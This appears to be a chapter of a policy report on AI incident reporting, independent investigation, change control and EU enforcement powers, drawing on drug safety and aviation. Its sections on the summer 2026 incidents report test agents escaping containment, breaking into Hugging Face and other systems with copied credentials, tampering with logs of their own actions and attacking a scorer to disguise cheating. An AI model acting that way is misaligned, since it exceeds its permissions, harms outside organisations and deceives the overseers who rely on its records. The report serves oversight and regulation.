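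Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001 that regulators look more closely when there are at least three such reports, the PRR is at least 2, and a chi-squared test, which measures how surprising the difference is, gives at least 4. The example meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 150. This does not prove that the new drug is the cause, since doctors may be giving it to patients whose livers were already failing.

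The PRR also doesn't show how common the harm is, because its denominator is reports, not patients. Twenty reports might come from 2,000 patients or from 2 million. Most cases also never reach the regulator. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 333 cases.

If people underreported every illness and every drug to the same degree, the PRR would stay the same. But if a newspaper article doubles the reports of liver failure for the new drug, the PRR rises to 18, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. If another drug is notorious for liver failure and adds 4,500 such reports to the comparison group, the PRR falls to about 1.1, which hides the new drug's danger.

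Voluntary reports work best for harms that are sudden, distinctive and rare among people not exposed to the product. In 1999, American health officials suspended use of RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine, after only 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000, too low for the pre-approval trials to have measured reliably.

The harm from Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999, was much harder to detect through reports. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people with arthritis anyway, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the pill and report it. The decisive evidence came from studies that compared rates of harm between groups of patients. In a trial of about 8,000 people published in 2000, there were 20 heart attacks among those taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking an older painkiller, although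 the paper left out three of the 20. Merck suggested that the older drug might be protecting the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 with a placebo. An analysis led by the FDA scientist David Graham estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

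In 2007, Congress required the FDA, the American drug regulator, to build a system that searches the health records of at least 100 million people, so that the agency would no longer depend on doctors to suspect that a drug was causing harm.

Many harms from AI, like those from Vioxx, are hard to recognize in individual cases. Few claimants would report a wrong refusal by the welfare agency as a fault in an AI system. Suppose 20,000 of the agency's 200,000 claims come from people with irregular hours, and they receive 3,800 of its 4,000 wrong refusals. The error rate is then 19% for them and about 0.1% for everyone else. A random sample of all decisions would quickly reveal this difference, even if complaints never did.

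Public counts of AI incidents also leave out how much the systems are used. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that recorded incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and describes these figures as severe underestimates. AI use also grew during that year, so the 55% increase is weak evidence about whether each use became riskier. Williams and Scurrell regard drug safety monitoring as the closest precedent for tracking harms that build up slowly. AI providers could improve on it because they know how often people use their systems, and regulators could require them to report that figure alongside the incidents.

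### What AI companies must report

Three laws in Europe and the United States now contain four sets of duties to report AI incidents, though two of the four have little or no practical effect yet.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the EU's code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
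| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authority of the country where it happened | Same as Article 55 |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
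| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Modelled on California's |

Legislators have already amended some of these duties. The European law of July 2026 postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 73 will probably have little to apply to before December 2027. New York rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026.

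The United States has no equivalent federal law. Representative Nathaniel Moran has introduced a bill that would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents, according to PYMNTS. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. The bill would cover attempts by models to evade human oversight.

The main weakness of the existing laws is that they mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Europe defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Most of California's reporting triggers also require actual harm. A model that escapes from a test but damages nothing may therefore not have to be reported, whereas a fire on board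 an airliner must be reported even if the crew puts it out.

Ortega proposes a broader trigger for reporting. Before releasing a frontier system, the provider would write down why the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would then count as an incident, and the provider would have 24 hours to report it. This would include near misses. However, a provider that made vague claims would have less to report, so the agency would also have to check the claims. The proposal covers only publicly released systems, but the most serious incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests inside companies.

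### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards, and the test environment had no direct internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

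OpenAI had warnings before the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. In late May, an internal team noticed that models were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents using the message board to move around the network. Constantin reports that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. According to Forlini, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. A week later it added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

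OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. It began on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. A misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. In the most serious case, a model copied credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

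Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

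Legal deadlines would have done little to speed up these discoveries. They generally start running when a company learns of an incident or its model's role in it, so a company can leave its logs unread without missing the deadline. OpenAI's deadline might have started running only on 20 July, and Anthropic's for the January intrusion only in August. A duty to monitor tests and report escapes might have helped more, since OpenAI's team already knew about the first escape in May.

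It is also unclear whether existing laws cover these events. Nobody is known to have died or been physically injured. California's deception trigger might apply to OpenAI's agents, which tampered with logs of their own actions, but OpenAI could argue that this did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) doubts that the EU's reporting rules cover the unreleased prototype that did most of the work. Constantin also reports that lawyers disagree about whether a research exemption covers such tests. That question is now before the AI Office, which has asked both companies for information, according to the same paper.

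### What an independent investigator would have added

OpenAI invited METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

In July OpenAI said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood later found that the models could already produce the answers for any task, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Better protection of the test answers would not have removed that motive.

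Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them partly to operational security, but also to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. There is nothing wrong with revising a first account, but an outsider should have access to the evidence before the company settles on an explanation.

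METR and Redwood could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July. According to the statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026), the scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and OpenAI's investigation process. METR and Redwood therefore did not examine why staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, a question an NTSB investigator would probably have started with.

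*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months before the incident that OpenAI was not monitoring models properly during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. An investigator with subpoena power could have obtained the relevant emails and questioned everyone involved.

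Hugging Face, the victim, also lacked any such power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, and that OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July. The two companies did cooperate on the investigation, but if they had fallen out, Hugging Face would have had to go to court for the rest of the evidence.

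METR has since set out what a full investigation needs, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also retrain without parts of that data to see what caused the behaviour. Preserving evidence therefore means keeping the models, the test environment and the training data as well as the logs. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype after the attack. That could have preserved it for investigators, but only if someone could require OpenAI to keep and decrypt it.

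Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an AI incident. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes their proposal for a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. The body could open an investigation only after a defined trigger and would have to limit it to the incident concerned.

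A statutory investigator could be slow. METR and Redwood published within about five weeks of OpenAI's announcement, while the Washington crash investigation took a year. After a year, most of the AI models involved in an incident would probably be out of use. Early bulletins and urgent recommendations would reduce the delay. The investigating body would also have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts. Both problems are reasons to keep the body small and let it hire outside researchers, as long as it decides what they investigate.

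### Blame-free reporting and accountability

Anthropic wrote its July account in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", a software engineering practice in which teams look for weaknesses in a system rather than someone to blame. As with NASA's reporting scheme, the reasoning is that people who fear punishment hide mistakes, which their colleagues then repeat. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the test continue know best what the alert looked like and what pressure they were under. They are more likely to explain this honestly if they won't lose their jobs for it.

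Marcus argues that OpenAI's management should be replaced, and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. A blame-free process would be hard to defend if it shielded executives who ignored explicit warnings. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while the people who approve a risky test rarely suffer if it goes wrong.

Aviation's immunity is narrow, which answers much of this objection. It protects people who made an honest mistake and reported it quickly, and excludes deliberate violations and accidents. An AI scheme could similarly protect an engineer who reports an escape, while leaving the company liable for the damage and executives answerable if they chose to ignore her. SB 53 already requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. Employees still need an outside channel for cases where the executives are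 the problem.

Removing names from incident reports would protect people less in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed report would often identify the company and perhaps the team. The body that receives reports could publish combined findings at first, as METR did in May 2026 when it documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions. Like NASA in aviation, the receiving body should have no power to punish, and it should be able to warn other developers immediately.

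Congress dealt with a similar conflict over accident investigations by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts can still obtain the underlying facts. A similar rule for OpenAI would keep an investigator's conclusions about the on-call staff out of a damages trial, but Hugging Face could still ask a judge for the logs and the executives' emails.

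## Approving changes to a system already in use

Most investigations end with a recommended fix, which changes a product that somebody has already approved. Approval normally covers one version, so it can go out of date as soon as the provider changes the system, just as an audit finding can.

Change control rules specify which changes to an approved product need new approval. A regulator can require new approval for every significant change, approve a planned range of changes in advance, or allow changes without prior approval and check the results later.

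Requiring a new approval for each change gives the strongest assurance but is slow. The FDA aims to decide most routine device applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. If a provider released new versions as often as DeepSeek, a regulator working at the FDA's pace would usually be reviewing a model that customers had already stopped using. Approving a planned range of changes in advance is faster, but only for changes that someone foresaw. Letting the provider make changes without prior approval is fastest, but users bear the risk until someone notices a problem.

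### Change control plans for medical AI

The FDA has the most developed version of advance approval. A law that Congress passed in December 2022 lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan together, the maker can carry out the changes listed in the plan without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

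The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the maker expects to make it, whether software or a person will carry it out, and whether it will apply to every device or only to those at some hospitals. The FDA wants these changes to be few, specific and testable. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control those risks.

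The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can go to court to seize the product or stop sales. A maker will usually need a new application to change the plan itself, so it can't lower a pass mark after a disappointing test.

### Two updates to a lung-scan model

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change control plan. The first version used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath).

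The plan requires sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, to exceed 30%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software clears, must exceed 80%. The plan also requires good evidence that the new version is no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first on either measure.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

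| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version may be no better than the first, since both intervals include zero. But a loss of 10 points is very unlikely, so the update passes and falls inside the plan.

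If Imvaria found that a third version could also diagnose a different lung disease just as accurately, that update would fall outside the plan, because the plan contains no test for the new claim. In a similar hypothetical example from the FDA, software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays learns to spot collapsed lungs equally well, and its maker would need a new application. Even a listed change can fall outside a plan. In another FDA example, a maker retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised.

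Comparing each update with the first version prevents a slow decline. Suppose a model starts with 90% sensitivity and each update only has to come within 10 points of the previous one. Four updates that each lose 5 points would all pass, and sensitivity would fall to 70%.

Both versions of Fibresolve found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was well preserved, and a minimum set for overall performance does not reveal this. Reusing the same 300 patients for every update would make the test less reliable, because a developer would gradually learn what scores well on those scans. Imvaria employs some of the people who published the comparison, so an independent test on new patients would be more convincing.

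### Few plans and little monitoring

Most makers do not use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Yet a 2026 analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm* found that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. The two figures cover different groups of devices. Many updates are also small enough that the maker only has to document them in its own files, so outsiders have to trust the maker's judgement about which updates are that small.

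Monitoring after approval is rarer still. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

In one study cited by *From model failure to system harm*, only 43 of 903 AI-enabled medical devices had been recalled. That could mean the devices are safe or that few people are checking them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* finds that recalls were concentrated soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. It suggests making clearances lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would give makers a reason to monitor their devices that they don't have under a permanent clearance.

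### How the 737 MAX changed after reviewers had looked

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a change can escape review even in a heavily regulated industry. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the MAX as a variant of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, so it mainly reviewed what was new. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

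In the original design, MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed turns. It needed both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS repeatedly.

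The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. By November 2016 they were responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Boeing also asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA, which had been told only about the weaker version, agreed.

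Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a false reading from one sensor caused MCAS, an automated flight-control function, to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing expanded MCAS before the FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, but this was still a failure of change control, because officials had formed their view of one version and approved another. Delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA could not have checked every part itself, and some of its own staff knew about the change. No procedure forced the people who knew to tell those whose decisions depended on it.

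Congress addressed this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail, and report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and the law forbids managers from interfering with that work.

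An AI provider could disclose changes in the same way. If an update lets the welfare agency's system stop payments, when before it could only recommend refusals, the provider should have to tell the regulator, even if the product's name and model stay the same.

### Substantial modification in the EU

After a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count.

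This resembles the American plan, but with much weaker review. The FDA reads a device maker's plan before authorising it, whereas European providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most Annex III uses, including welfare. The provider of the welfare system would therefore write the list of planned changes, decide whether a new change was on it, and repeat the assessment if it was not. A national authority could challenge these decisions later if it found out about them.

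Under the EU AI Act, a welfare agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so someone remains responsible for the changed system. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a different test for general-purpose models. A company that modifies one generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure, but this test can miss important changes, because a new system prompt uses no training computation and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

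Providers of high-risk systems must also have a post-market monitoring plan. Under it, they must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and check whether the system still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. Monitoring can catch problems that change control misses, because a system can get worse without anyone altering it. If many more claimants start working irregular hours, the welfare model will wrongly refuse more people even though the model has not changed. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties do not apply yet.

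### Four kinds of change

None of the three approaches suits every change to an AI system.

| Change | Fresh approval | Planned range | Freedom with later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Delays routine improvements | Works well, because the task and the tests stay the same | Works if someone keeps testing on recent cases |
| A new tool, such as power to stop payments | Suitable, because the system can do new kinds of harm | Works only if the plan names the tool and limits its use | The first warning may be the harm itself |
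| Changed system instructions | Impractical for every edit | Works if each version must pass the same tests | Needs a record of every version |
| A different underlying model | Suitable for high-stakes uses | Difficult, because nobody knows how the next model will fail | Needs the old model to stay available |

The effect of changing a system's instructions is easy to underestimate. The 2025 changes to the system prompts of X's chatbot Grok, for example, required no retraining. A regulator should therefore classify changes by how they affect what a system does and is permitted to do, rather than by how much code or computation they involve.

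On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists the parts that may change after approval, including the underlying model, the prompts, the guardrails, and how the device retrieves information. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that the change may come from the model's developer rather than the device maker. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the developer's model can influence which requests a device refuses. A hospital's diagnostic assistant could therefore start refusing questions it used to answer, even if its maker had changed nothing.

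The FDA is considering a voluntary scheme in which model developers would file confidential information about their models for use in device reviews. The agency's options for handling changes range from having the maker record them in its own files to requiring FDA authorisation beforehand, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A confidential file would help reviewers, but a developer could still alter or retire a model at short notice. Makers of high-stakes products need a contract that fixes the model version and gives them time to test its replacement.

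The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It might rerun standard tests periodically or have clinicians review samples of real outputs. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has allowed for this approach before but has been reluctant to use it, and that the monitoring may require new legal powers. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper changes no policy. The paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

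### When waiting does more harm

While a safety fix is under review, the old fault keeps causing harm. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without well-designed change control plans, useful improvements to surgical AI could reach patients late.

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an update is harmful, g the number of errors a good update prevents each day, and D the length of the review in days. Let b be the number of errors a harmful update adds each day, and T the number of days before someone notices and reverses it. If the review would catch every harmful update, releasing immediately causes fewer errors when

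(1 − p) × g × D > p × b × T

The welfare agency makes about 11 wrong refusals a day. Suppose an update has a 90% chance of halving that number and a 10% chance of adding 22 a day, and review takes 90 days. Releasing the update immediately would prevent an expected 0.9 × 5.5 × 90, or about 445, wrong refusals. If the agency would notice a harmful update within two weeks, immediate release would also add an expected 0.1 × 22 × 14, or about 31. If noticing took a year, it would add about 803. Immediate release is better only if the agency would catch a harmful update within about 200 days.

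Freedom to change a system in use depends on fast monitoring, which few medical AI devices seem to have. It also depends on whether any harm can be repaired. An agency can later pay a claimant it wrongly refused, but rolling back a change can't help passengers after their aircraft has crashed.

After the first MAX crash, Boeing began rewriting MCAS. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer up to 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked, and the second crash happened before the new software was ready. The United States then grounded the MAX for 20 months. The corrected MCAS compares readings from two sensors and activates only once for each event.

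The FAA could have grounded the aircraft in December instead of accepting that delay or allowing untested software into service. Regulators can often restrict a faulty function while they review the fix. The welfare agency could send every claim from someone with irregular hours to a caseworker until the new version passes its tests.

Some changes should take effect immediately, with review afterwards. FDA rules let makers of the highest-risk devices strengthen a warning before the agency approves the new wording. An AI provider could likewise switch off a dangerous tool first and report it the same day. Stricter filters need more care, because a filter that stops a medical chatbot from giving dangerous advice may also stop it from telling someone to call an ambulance.

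## Regulators' powers to demand, correct and withdraw

Someone must have the authority to order that a faulty function be restricted while a fix is under review. For general-purpose AI models in Europe, the European Commission has had that authority since 2 August 2026 and exercises it mainly through its AI Office.

A corrective order is a binding instruction to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a system. The EU AI Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recalling one as getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Commission can also recall a model, but these definitions cover only AI systems, and the Act does not explain what recalling a model would involve.

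### From a question to a recall

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is informal technical talks with companies, and it uses its formal powers only when talks are not enough.

The mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission decides what to ask for and must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A provider can ask for more time or claim that some of the material is a trade secret, but it can be punished for refusing, even if its model breaks no rule.

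The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, for example to investigate a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission then decides what access to demand and whether to appoint outside experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' work. This stops the provider from learning the test questions, but the Commission may then hold the only record of what its evaluators did, so it should keep that record in a tamper-evident log that a court can check.

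A provider can object that an expert is not independent. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it may count against some of the evaluators who know frontier models best, since they often gained that knowledge by working with the developers.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The article's term is "requesting" measures, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

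The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such condition for withdrawal. Read literally, it makes the most drastic remedy procedurally easier to use than a milder one, although the general duty to act proportionately should keep the Commission from exploiting this gap.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

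Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can usually read the unredacted file under confidentiality terms.

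The provider can also go to court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, and the court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider normally has two months to sue. The decision stays in force unless the court suspends it, so a withdrawn model would usually stay off the market during the case.

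### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

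The AI Office then turned to the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the summer. Constantin reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss models escaping human control.

By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, and had publicly used only the mildest of its formal powers in these cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that it might open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

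It has few people for anything more ambitious. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives that figure for the unit that evaluates models. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports 38 additional staff for the AI Office, and the journalist Ana Pisonero Hernández had earlier counted 40 people working on AI safety out of 140. These figures probably count different groups, but all of them are small. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

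Outsiders can help a small office decide what to investigate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a confidential channel for employees of AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models. An engineer whose managers ignored a warning about an escape could now take that warning to the AI Office.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

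OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the Commission has no authority over what happened in their tests. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market or into service. According to *Recital 25*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the exclusion is meant to keep the Act from undermining research and extends to testing a future product. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, concludes that experiments and training before any deployment fall outside the Act, but is less certain about general-purpose models used inside a company.

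The Commission can reply that some duties apply during development. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, which may be months before release. Lexis+ notes that the Commission's questions and answers on the Act recognise such duties. Stanciuc's article reports that people familiar with the case think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

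The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This gives the Commission another argument, because the models reached real companies' systems. The argument is weak, since the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its test to leave the laboratory.

Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which model did what. The OpenAI incident involved an unreleased prototype and Sol, which Stan describes as the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the European market in July, it was not being tested before release. The exemption fits the prototype much better.

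The Commission's best case is probably that the companies managed risk inadequately for the models they sell, with the escapes as evidence. It would then not have to treat each failed test as an offence. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the power to fine providers began only after the July attack, so OpenAI could still argue that the Commission cannot punish earlier conduct. A failure that continued into August would be easier to pursue.

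If the companies win, a developer could run its riskiest experiments without answering to the AI Office until it released something. European legislators would then have to decide whether to regulate some kinds of testing directly. A rule limited to testing hacking ability or testing models with their safeguards removed would not affect ordinary research.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

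The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the start date of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) gives the later date for older general-purpose models.

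| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Supervision of general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
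| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as welfare, credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already had in use |

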